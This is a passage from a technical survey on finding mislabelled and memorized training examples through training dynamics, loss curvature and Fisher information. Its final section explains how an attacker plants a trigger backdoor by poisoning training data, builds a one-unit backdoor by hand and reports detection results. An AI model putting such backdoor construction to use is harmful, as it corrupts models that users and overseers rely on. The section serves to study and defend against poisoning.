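Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the scores a network gives to each class before it turns them into probabilities. If z_y is the score of the label y that the example has in the training set, the margin in epoch t is

M⁽ᵗ⁾(x, y) = z_y⁽ᵗ⁾(x) − max_{i≠y} z_i⁽ᵗ⁾(x).

It is positive when the network predicts the training label. The area under the margin (AUM) is its average over T epochs:

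AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ M⁽ᵗ⁾(x, y).

With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the table's losses also determine the AUM. The AUM is 3.5 for the typical example, 0.8 for the rare one and −0.3 for the mislabelled one.

A threshold of zero would work here, but not in general. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create examples that are certain to be wrong and see how they score:

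1. Add a fake class to a dataset with N examples and c classes.
2. Move N/(c + 1) randomly chosen examples into it, so that it is about as large as a real class. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 4,100.
3. Train the network until the point where the learning rate would first drop, recording every margin.
4. Find the AUM that 99% of the fake-class examples fall below, and flag every other example at or below it.
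5. Repeat with different examples in the fake class, to check the ones that were in it the first time.

The two shortened runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run. A fake class is better than random real labels because a random label could accidentally correct an existing error.

The threshold probably flags too many images rather than too few. An unusual image in the fake class has few similar images that would train the network to predict a different label for it, so its AUM should be relatively high for that class. The 99% rule sets the threshold near the AUMs of such images, where the AUMs of correctly labelled rare images may also lie.

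Pleiss and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-32 networks and random wrong labels. Precision and recall were both at least 90% when many labels were wrong, but they were lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, when few were wrong. They then removed the flagged images and retrained. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained on only the correctly labelled images reached 9.7%.

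With 20% of CIFAR-100's labels made wrong, training on the cleaned data gave a slightly lower error (34.5%) than training on only the correctly labelled images (35.5%). CIFAR-100 already contains ambiguous and mislabelled images, which the method can also remove. On the unaltered dataset, removing 13% of the images lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. When Feldman and Zhang removed images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell because they had picked images that helped with similar test images. Filtering by AUM apparently removes enough harmful images to outweigh the loss of any useful ones.

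Pleiss and colleagues stop training early so that the network doesn't memorize the difficult examples. As a result, the network often hasn't yet memorized a wrong label when the detector flags it. A low AUM shows that the other examples contradict a label, and a network trained for longer would have to memorize that label to fit it.

### Cumulative sample loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose the total in the last column of the table. If ℓ(wₜ, z) is the loss on example z with the weights at step t, the cumulative sample loss (CSL) is

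CSL(z) = Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, z).

They connect it to Feldman's memorization score in three steps. First, they use the chain rule to show that the loss gradient with respect to the input is at most a constant times the gradient with respect to the weights. Gradient descent drives the weight gradients down, so it drives the input gradients down as well. Second, they define an example's learning time as the first step at which its average squared input gradient falls below a threshold, and prove that the average learning time of a group limits its average memorization. Third, they prove that average CSL limits average learning time. Together these give

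E[mem(z)] ≤ (E[CSL(z)] + β − ξ) / L,

where L is the largest possible loss, β is the most that removing one training example can change the loss on any example, and ξ is an offset that brings CSL into the right range.

The inequality rules out heavy memorization in a group with a low CSL, but a high CSL doesn't prove memorization. An example that the network never fits has a very high CSL but a memorization score near zero.

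The assumptions also fit mislabelled examples badly. Removing a memorized example changes the loss on that example a lot, so β must be large, which makes the limit uninformative. Ravikumar and colleagues show that they can drop β if an untrained network's loss on an example is, on average, at least as high as that of a network trained without it. This condition is reasonable for correct labels but probably fails for a deer labelled "horse". An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, while a good network trained without the photograph might give "horse" a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. The theory is therefore weakest for the examples the detector finds best, and the case for CSL rests mainly on experiments.

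In those experiments, Ravikumar and colleagues changed 1 to 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at random and trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs. A mislabelled image had a higher CSL than a correctly labelled one in 98 to 99% of random pairs. This is an excellent ranking, but wrong labels are scarce when the error rate is low. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, there are 500 wrong labels, and the figure of 98.45% means that on average about 770 correctly labelled images rank above a mislabelled one. (A few wrong labels far down the list could account for much of this average.)

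On the unaltered CIFAR-100, the images with the highest CSL included duplicates with conflicting labels, such as "crab" and "spider". Training on one copy makes the network worse at fitting the other, so it has trouble with both. When near-duplicates share a label, training on one helps the network fit the other, so they should have a low CSL.

Computing CSL adds almost no work to training, which calculates the losses anyway. Like AUM, it requires storing only one number per example. But someone has to record the total while the network trains, because one can't recover the loss history from the finished network alone, whereas one can still measure activation patterns and distances to boundaries. Saved checkpoints help if they go back to before the network fitted the wrong labels.

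### Learning times, forgetting and entropy

Some detectors record only whether each prediction was correct. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) records the first step from which the network's prediction always matches the example's label. In the table, this is epoch 4 for both the rare and the mislabelled example, so the measure can't separate them.

*Unified Regularity Measures for Sample-wise Learning and Generalization* (2021) defines a forgetting event as the network predicting an example's label correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. The rare example in the table has one such event, between epochs 2 and 3. The mislabelled example has none, because the network gets it wrong three times in a row and then right. The typical example also has none, so a count of forgetting events would flag only the rare one. Counting the epochs with a wrong prediction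 would work better here, giving 0 for the typical example, 2 for the rare one and 3 for the mislabelled one.

Studies disagree on how well wrong labels can be detected from when a network first predicts an example's given label. Ravikumar and colleagues found that this identified random wrong labels no better than chance. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) used it to flag 20% of the images in a version of CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, and it found about 81% of the wrong labels. They rank it well below measures averaged over all epochs, because a network's predictions fluctuate and it may briefly predict a wrong label by accident. How often this happens could depend on the network and the learning rate, which might explain part of the disagreement.

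To measure second-split forgetting, one trains a network on half of the data, continues training it on the other half, and records how soon it stops predicting each label in the first half. In Ravikumar and colleagues' comparison, this measure ranked mislabelled examples above correctly labelled ones in 94 to 96% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 87 to 89% on CIFAR-100.

Entropy measures how undecided a network is, whatever the label. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that it usually falls steadily for correctly labelled medical images and stays high for mislabelled ones. However, the entropy curve of one difficult but correctly labelled photograph of a mole nearly coincides with that of a mislabelled one. They therefore count entropy as positive in epochs where the network predicts the training label and negative in the others, then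 add up the results. In the five-epoch example, ordinary entropy adds up to 2.7 for the rare example and 2.2 for the mislabelled one, which would make the rare one more suspicious. With signs, the sums are 0.02 and −0.49, and the lower sum correctly marks the mislabelled one as more suspicious.

### Errors that people make

Randomly changed labels are the easiest labelling errors to detect, because each one contradicts the labels of most similar images. Pickler and colleagues also compared detectors on natural errors. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels it missed equals the share of its flags that were false alarms. For CIFAR-10 they used two versions of the human labels described in the first section. One took the majority vote of the three workers, and the other used a wrong label wherever any worker had given one. Clothing1M and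 Food-101N contain clothing and food photographs with natural labelling errors.

The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed. The last method averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then calculates a margin from the averages.

| Dataset and type of error | Labels that are wrong | AUM | Average loss | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
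| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 50% | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, human majority | 9% | 23.9 | 26.3 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, any human error | 40% | 13.1 | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 29.1 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | 19% | 37.7 | 36.2 | 35.1 |

Average loss ranks examples in the same order as CSL, since it is CSL divided by the number of epochs. The three methods perform almost equally well on random errors, each finding more than 90% of the wrong labels. They miss from an eighth to more than a third of natural errors. Within CIFAR-10, the amount of noise does not explain the gap, because the methods miss a larger share of the human errors at 40% noise than of the random errors at either 20% or 50%.

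The margin has an advantage over the loss when wrong labels concentrate on a few similar classes. In another CIFAR-100 test, all the mislabelled examples from a given class had the same wrong label. Average loss missed 47% of these examples, and the AUM missed 22%. The loss depends only on the probability of the training label, while the margin compares that label with the highest-scoring other label. Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin of average probabilities as a default because it ranked near the top throughout, although other methods sometimes beat it.

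Some methods use more computation to predict each example with a network that never trained on it, which should prevent memorization from hiding the error. For the AUM, this usually made detection worse, perhaps because each network had less training data. Averaging over epochs mattered more. On sensor recordings of human activities, where the network had memorized many wrong labels, the loss in the last epoch missed 34% of the errors, while the loss averaged over epochs missed only 5%.

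Li and colleagues also report results on natural errors, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect detector. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, they compared labels derived from written reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. Signed entropy scored 83.6% and the AUM 80.3%. On CIFAR-100 with human errors, the scores were 81.4% and 74.5%. A method that uses no training history, and instead compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in an already trained network, reached 79.2%. By 2026, the best results on natural errors were good but well below those on random errors.

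Mislabelled examples are still hard to detect when few labels are wrong. Li and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in a collection of skin images and compared eleven methods. Signed entropy had the best F1 score, at only 50.4%, and its score dropped to 47.8% when the errors followed the mistakes of a trained classifier.

### Wrong labels that form a pattern

Natural errors are harder to detect because similar examples can share the same wrong label, and their gradients add up. Suppose five almost identical photographs of deer, unlike any other deer in the data, are all labelled "horse". In the first step, each moves by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 towards "horse", five times as far as the correctly labelled unusual deer moves towards its own label. The network therefore learns the systematic error before the rare example, and every score based on training history rates the error as more trustworthy.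 The deer that Lim and colleagues found among the human errors in CIFAR-10 formed a cluster of this kind.

In one extreme case, a class in Clothing1M has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, so the network learns what the class looks like mostly from mislabelled examples. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance on that class.

Automatic labelling can produce many such errors, because a rule that mislabels one example mislabels similar ones in the same way. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) therefore tests detectors on 19 tabular and text datasets labelled by combining several simple rules. It argues that these errors are more realistic than random label changes because they cluster where the rules disagree or cover the data poorly.

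### Rare examples and misleading backgrounds

The opposite mistake is to flag a rare example whose label is correct. In the calculation above, the network's output for the unusual deer moved towards its label by 0.5 in the first step, and it would have moved just as far towards "horse" if that had been the label. Without similar images in the training set, the training history contains no information about whether a label is right.

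*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) reports that, on artificial data, the network quickly forgot wrong labels in large subgroups during the second round of training, which made them distinguishable from rare examples. But it took about as long to forget wrong labels in rare subgroups as correctly labelled rare examples, and mostly kept predicting those wrong labels.

An example can also look rare because of a detail that has nothing to do with its label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A ResNet-50 learned the backgrounds much faster than the birds. In a simplified model of training, they prove that this happens when

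β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the background and the bird as features, and α is the share of images in which the two agree. If they agree in 95% of images, the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. Early in training, the expected loss is then above that of a coin flip for every bird on the wrong background and below it for every bird on the right one, however clearly the bird is visible. Fazla and Hashemi point out that this affects any score that rises with the loss, and they include the area under the margin. A perfectly clear landbird over water can therefore look like a labelling error.

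One method trains a network that learns mainly the background and a second that learns what the first leaves out, then adds up each example's losses over training separately for each network. A clear landbird over water should have a high total in the first network and a low one in the second. The method uses these totals to choose small, balanced training sets, but they might also help identify wrong labels, because a landbird on land with the label "waterbird" should have a high total in both networks.

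## Loss curvature and where memorized examples sit in the weights

The loss on an example depends on the input and the weights, and one can change either while holding the other fixed. Small changes to the input show how the network's function behaves around the example, which region counts and local complexity also measure. Small changes to the weights show which parts of the network the prediction relies on. In both cases, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. The two kinds of curvature are easy to confuse, but a memorized example often has high curvature in its input while the weight directions that support it often have low curvature when averaged over the whole dataset.

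### Curvature around an input

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image has over nine million entries. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, estimate its overall size without writing it out:

1. Draw a random vector v in which every entry is +1 or −1.
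2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, once at the image x and once at x + hv, with h = 0.001.
3. Subtract the first gradient from the second. The result is approximately hHv. Square its length.
4. Average over ten random vectors, and then over all the epochs of training.

Apart from a constant factor, this average estimates tr(H²), the sum of H's squared eigenvalues. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 3 and −1, then Hv is (±3, ±1) and its squared length is always 9 + 1 = 10. Because the eigenvalues are squared, upward and downward curvature both increase the sum. Each image needs eleven gradient computations per epoch, which is far less work than training thousands of networks but much more than recording the loss.

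Garg and colleagues changed 1 to 10% of the labels at random and trained ResNet-18 networks until they overfitted. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which the mislabelled image had higher curvature than the correctly labelled one.

| Labels changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 97.4 | 90.9 |
| 4% | 99.9 | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 92.9 | 84.3 |

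On MNIST with 1% of the labels changed, the network reached 100% training accuracy, so it had memorized all 600 wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, curvature did better than Confident Learning, which finds errors using networks that did not train on the example. With 10% of the labels wrong, the two methods performed about equally. Cumulative sample loss reached 98 to 99% in similar tests on both CIFAR datasets, so there is little reason to compute curvature only to find random labelling errors. Garg and colleagues don't claim that curvature is the best method for this.

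Like cumulative sample loss, curvature detected duplicates with conflicting labels, which the retraining scores had missed. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs. On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. Duplicates with the same label did not have unusually high curvature.

### A linear network with a curved loss

A ReLU network is exactly affine inside a linear region, but the loss there can still have curvature. The loss is computed from probabilities, and the softmax that turns the class scores into those probabilities is not linear.

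Inside one region, the class scores are s = Ax + b. The cross-entropy loss for label y is

L(x) = ln Σ_c exp(s_c) − s_y.

The last term is affine in x and contributes no curvature. Differentiating the first term twice gives

H = Aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)A,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities. With two classes, this reduces to a single direction, in which the curvature is p(1 − p)‖a‖². Here p is the probability of either class and a is the slope of the difference between the two scores. The curvature is largest when the network is undecided and vanishes when it is certain. The label y has dropped out altogether, so within a linear region a wrong label can affect the curvature only by having changed the weights during training.

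The bump network from the first section shows how measuring curvature differs from measuring regions. At the mislabelled point the score is 1, which gives the label "red" a probability of 0.73. The slope is 1, so the curvature is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. At the correctly labelled point 3.5, which is close to the true class boundary, the score is −0.5 and the curvature is 0.24. Exact curvature would therefore rank an ordinary point above the memorized one, even though the memorized point has by far the smaller region.

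In practice, however, the estimate takes a finite step, which can cross into another region. With a step of 0.05 from the mislabelled point, the estimated curvature is still about 0.20. A step of 0.15 lands on one of the steep sides of the bump, where the slope is 31 or −29, and the estimate jumps to over 100. At the point 3.5, the estimate stays at 0.24. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing every pixel value by 0.001 moves the image by 0.001 × √3,072, or about 0.055. Nearly every input of a wide network lies very close to some boundary, so such a step probably crosses many of them. The published curvature scores therefore combine the softmax's curvature with changes in slope at region boundaries. A boundary contributes little if the slope barely changes there. This is an advantage over local complexity, which counts every boundary equally.

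Confidence can hide both contributions. Multiplying all the scores of the bump network by ten leaves every region and prediction unchanged but lowers the curvature at the mislabelled point from 0.20 to about 0.005. The jumps at boundaries also shrink, for the same reason that a confident fit shrinks self-influence.

Training does something similar. Garg and colleagues found that the average curvature around CIFAR-100 training images rose until about epoch 20, when the network began to overfit, and then fell. To see why, they trained a network on 30 points in the plane, some with wrong labels. Once every point was on the correct side of the boundary, the class scores kept moving further apart while the predictions hardly changed across the plane. They therefore average curvature over epochs instead of measuring it in the finished network. The curvature around validation images kept rising,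 so an unusually flat loss around an image in a finished network may mean that the network trained on it.

### Bounds on memorization and privacy

The group that later proposed cumulative sample loss also tried to explain why curvature should track memorization. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

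|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) · E[tr(Hᵢ)] + c,

c = [ρE‖α‖³/6 + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ]/L.

Here m is the number of training examples, and Hᵢ is the Hessian at example i in a network trained without that example. The proof makes six assumptions:

- The loss always lies between 0 and L.
- The Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance.
- Leaving out one training example changes the expected loss on new data by at most β.
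- The training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most γ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The expected loss of the trained network is within Δ of that of the true pattern.
- The training set also contains a slightly shifted copy of the example, at a displacement α.

The offset c is the same for every example, so the bound has the form of a straight line in the curvature. Ravikumar and colleagues also found a roughly linear trend in experiments, after fitting the slope and the offset to the data. As a guarantee, though, the bound is weak. With 50,000 examples, a gap γ of only a thousandth of L already adds 200 to a limit on a score that can never exceed 1. The last assumption is also least plausible for the examples of interest, since a rare or mislabelled image is unlikely to have a near-copy with the same label. And in a ReLU network the slope jumps at region boundaries,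 so no finite ρ exists there. A final mismatch is that the theorem uses tr(H), whereas the experiments estimate tr(H²). (For two classes inside one linear region, the two rank examples identically.)

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, replace the assumptions about stability and near-copies with others about the network and the optimizer. The main term in their bound is 3/2 times the curvature times the squared distance to the nearest training example. An example can therefore have a large memorization score only if it is far from its neighbours, the loss around it is sharply curved, or the remaining constant is large. That constant still grows with the size of the dataset, and they call the result "a plausibility argument".

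The links to privacy use differential privacy, which has a precise definition. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of possible networks by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε means strong privacy. The limit on memorization follows in two lines. If networks trained with the example predict its label with probability P, those trained without it must do so with probability at least e^(−ε)P. The difference is at most P(1 − e^(−ε)), so

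mem(i) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

This limit is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is 0.99995, which rules out almost nothing. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 private networks with ε from 1 to 50 and measured the scores of 500 CIFAR-100 images that ordinary networks strongly memorize. The average scores rose with ε but stayed well below the limit, so private training prevents more memorization than the theorem guarantees.

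The remaining theorem bounds the average curvature of a private network by L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus another offset. The factor m + 1 makes this bound very loose for large datasets. The bound also applies to the average over all inputs, so it does not connect the curvature at one image with that image's privacy.

### Curvature tests for diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they sometimes reproduce a training image. Two 2026 papers test whether curvature can reveal this. Sule and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and on two sets of faces. The average curvature around training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies, and in the face models it diverged from the curvature around held-out images at about the point where copying began to rise sharply. But the curvature at a single training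 image did not predict how often the model copied it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, look for the copied parts of generated images. They use the curvature of the log-probability, which is high wherever the model tightly constrains a pixel's value. A prompt for a black background also constrains pixels this way, so they subtract the curvature of a less closely fitted model, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of ordinary prompts, raw curvature detected 8% of the memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and subtracting the curvature of the model without the prompt raised this to 98%. A similar baseline might help with classifiers, where rare and ambiguous images also have high curvature, but this would need testing.

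### Curvature in the weights

For weights, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Fisher information. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|xᵢ) gᵢ_c gᵢ_cᵀ, with gᵢ_c = ∇ log p(c|xᵢ).

The gradient is taken with respect to the weights, i runs over the N examples, and c runs over the classes. A small change d in the weights changes the predictions by about ½dᵀFd in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Each class counts in proportion to its predicted probability, so the formula does not use the training labels. An eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which a small change to the weights alters many predictions, or alters a few by a large amount.

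A direction can be very sharp for one example but almost flat for the dataset, because the dataset's curvature is an average over examples. Suppose that 1,000 examples all depend on one direction, each with curvature 1, and that a single memorized example depends on another, with curvature 50. The average curvature is about 1 in the first direction but only about 50/1,000 = 0.05 in the second. For the same reason, the inverse Hessian in influence functions gives more weight to directions that few other examples constrain.

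Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this to remove memorized text from language models. The full Fisher matrix of a large model is out of reach, so for each weight matrix W they used the same two small matrices as EK-FAC, A from the layer's inputs and G from the gradients at its output. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, then W is a sum of pieces

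W = Σ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and the piece for i and j has curvature λᵢμⱼ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

They applied this edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a competing method that learns from a list of memorized passages, the model completed 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

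Curvature may not account for the whole effect. Deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no gradients or training data, gave 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity. The advantage of curvature was clearer in a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the model predicted from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit restored the true label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% for the singular-value edit, and raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%.

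Low-curvature directions also support abilities that few inputs need. After the edit, the language model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% on recalling facts without a source text and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced every step of the original solution but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell more for rare facts than for common ones. The edit therefore separates widely used directions from narrowly used ones, which support other abilities as well as memorized passages.

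### Random images and wrong labels in a ResNet

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the idea on a network small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise, each with a random label. The noise had the same mean and variance as a randomly chosen class. The network reached 100% training accuracy, so it had memorized all 500. They then replaced one layer's weights w with their projection onto the top k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix,

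w_k = Σⱼ≤k (uⱼ·w)uⱼ,

and left the other layers alone.

In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on ordinary training and test images, while fewer than 30% of the random images kept their labels. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so this is about a tenth of the directions. In the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and random images rose together as k increased. By that stage the network represents both kinds of image similarly, which is consistent with the results of Feldman and Zhang's last-layer retraining.

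Wrong labels were harder to separate. In a second network, Bernstein and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Projecting the first layer again affected mislabelled images more than correctly labelled ones, but the separation was less complete. In a late convolutional layer, the result depended on which images they used to compute the Fisher matrix. When they used only correctly labelled images, the top directions favoured the true classes, and the network recovered many of the true labels. When they used a sample of the whole training set, the separation was much weaker, and in a version that covered all layers at once it failed. This way of finding wrong labels would therefore work best with a set of examples whose labels are known to be right.

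A further measurement helps explain the difference. Let cᵢ be the curvature that example i alone contributes to one eigenvector. The participation ratio

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

is 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer of the network with random images, ordinary images dominated the top directions and random images the bottom ones. In the network with wrong labels, the two groups contributed in the same proportion throughout. This makes sense for a layer that detects edges and colours, since a deer labelled "horse" looks like any other deer, and the Fisher information does not use its label.

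The network apparently memorized the random images partly through directions that they shared, rather than through a separate mechanism for each image. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine most important directions for a single random image, accuracy on the whole set of random images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for an ordinary image lowered test accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%.

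Bernstein and colleagues also solved a linear model in which deleting directions helps. It has r useful features, d features of pure noise with variance 1, and n training examples with some flipped labels. Least-squares fitting uses the noise features to match the flipped labels by chance. Deleting those features afterwards lowers the expected error on clean data by the variance of the label noise times

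d / (n − r − d − 1).

With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, that is about 11% of the noise variance. But a useful feature with variance below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), about 1.32 here, blends into the noise directions, so a cut based on variance removes part of it too. The loss of arithmetic and rare facts in OLMo-2 may be a larger version of this problem.

### Layers or units?

Despite the contrast between the first and last layers, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found little evidence in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorized examples sit in particular layers. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer with 10% random labels, then reset one layer (or block of layers) at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the last layers hardly affected the memorized labels, even when the earlier weights came from before the network had fitted them. The layers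 that mattered differed between networks and tended to matter for correctly labelled images too.

They also reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its random starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again predicted nearly 100% of the wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been retrained on the mislabelled images, so the other layers must have retained enough information to produce those labels. Failing this test does not show that a layer is needed to store the wrong labels, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution.

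These results are compatible with the Fisher projections. Maini and colleagues asked whether a memorized label needs the particular weights of one layer, while Bernstein and colleagues asked whether editing one layer can selectively damage memorized labels. If many layers carry the information, it need not be stored in any single one, but editing an early layer can still remove details that all later layers rely on. The type of layer may also matter. In small transformers that had memorized a set of linear rules, Bernstein and colleagues improved performance on new rules by cutting low-Fisher directions from a fully connected layer, but the same cut in the neighbouring attention layer was only harmful.

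Maini and colleagues found a difference between mislabelled and correctly labelled images at the level of single units. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they switched off the most important units of a ResNet-9 (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one by one until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical units were spread across the layers in much the same way for both groups.

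Unlike the four units that build the hand-made bump, these five channels also process every other image. The small count doesn't prove that they store the wrong label, because fewer removals will overturn a label that leads the other classes by a smaller margin, wherever the information is. As a detector, the number of units ranked a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one in 89% of pairs, compared with 87% for learning time and 93% for forgetting time.

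Training can force memorization into separate units. Maini and colleagues kept some units in each layer active for all images. They assigned each image a small set of the remaining units, which were active only when the network trained on that image. After training on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones, they switched off all the assigned units. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. The network also no longer predicted the given label for about 9% of the training images with unchanged labels. Most of these images were ambiguous, unusual or, on inspection, mislabelled in the original dataset.

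## Why backdoors leave a different trace from single memorized inputs

A memorized wrong label affects one training example and the inputs close to it, while a backdoor affects every input that contains its trigger, however different those inputs are otherwise. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to many training examples and giving them all the same wrong label. The network can then learn the trigger as a pattern shared by all these examples, so it doesn't need a special case for any of them.

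### A trigger that changes half of the input space

Take the classifier from the first section, with the score g(x) = x − 4, where positive means red. Give it a second input t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. One extra ReLU unit is enough for a backdoor:

f(x, t) = g(x) + M relu(t − τ).

Let M be 20 and τ be 0.5. Without the trigger, the extra unit is off and the network classifies every input as before. With the trigger, the unit adds 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the score is x + 6. This is positive for every x from 0 to 8, so the network always predicts red.

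The extra unit changes the score everywhere on one side of its only boundary, t = 0.5. With two inputs that side is a half-plane, and with more inputs it is a half-space. Suppose the training set has 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 altered ones, which are blue points with the trigger added and the label changed to "red". All 500 altered examples share one linear region and the 5,000 ordinary ones share the other, so a search for regions that contain only one training example flags nothing.

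A wide network has thousands of other units, which would put nearly every example in its own region, so the search would flag altered and ordinary examples alike. Boundary distance doesn't separate the two groups in the small network either, because every training example is exactly 0.5 from the boundary. The groups do differ in slope, because the score rises by 20 for each unit of t on the trigger's side and doesn't change with t on the other side.

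*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) constructs a similar backdoor by hand and derives how large its weight must be. Suppose an input has 100 features, each with a mean of 0.3 or −0.3 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1. A network that averages them is right about 99.9% of the time. The backdoor is an extra unit that takes one additional feature, normally random noise around zero, subtracts 3 and divides by 100, so it is off for nearly all ordinary inputs. If the trigger sets this feature to 5, the unit produces only 0.02. To overturn the correct class 99.9% of the time, its output weight must be about 30, compared with 1 for the ordinary units. Chan and Ong conclude that units that respond to a trigger tend to have unusually large weights.

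### Removing one altered example or all of them

A network trained on 499 of the 500 altered examples still learns the trigger. Leaving out one of them hardly changes any prediction, so each one has a memorization score near zero, like an example with many near-duplicates. If all 500 contributed equally, each would account for only 0.2 percentage points of the backdoor's success. Training on random subsets doesn't solve the problem, since a subset with 70% of the data still contains about 350 altered examples.

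Training networks with and without all 500 examples would show the effect of the whole group. The comparison is between the fractions of inputs with the trigger that the networks assign to the attacker's class. For a working backdoor, the difference is close to 1.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, report experiments close to this test. They added a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to CIFAR-10 images from one class and labelled them as another. They then removed the images their detector flagged and trained a new network. The table shows the percentage of marked test images that each network assigned to the attacker's class.

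| Attacker's class | Altered images | Success before removal | Altered images left | Success after removal | Success with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Cat | 500 | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% | 8.0% |

For the deer attack, removing the group lowered the success rate by about 98 percentage points. The first row shows that the effect doesn't grow in proportion to the number of altered images. With 250 altered images, the backdoor worked about three times out of four, but with 57 left it was almost gone. A single altered image can therefore seem unimportant both when there are too few to plant the backdoor and when there are more than enough.

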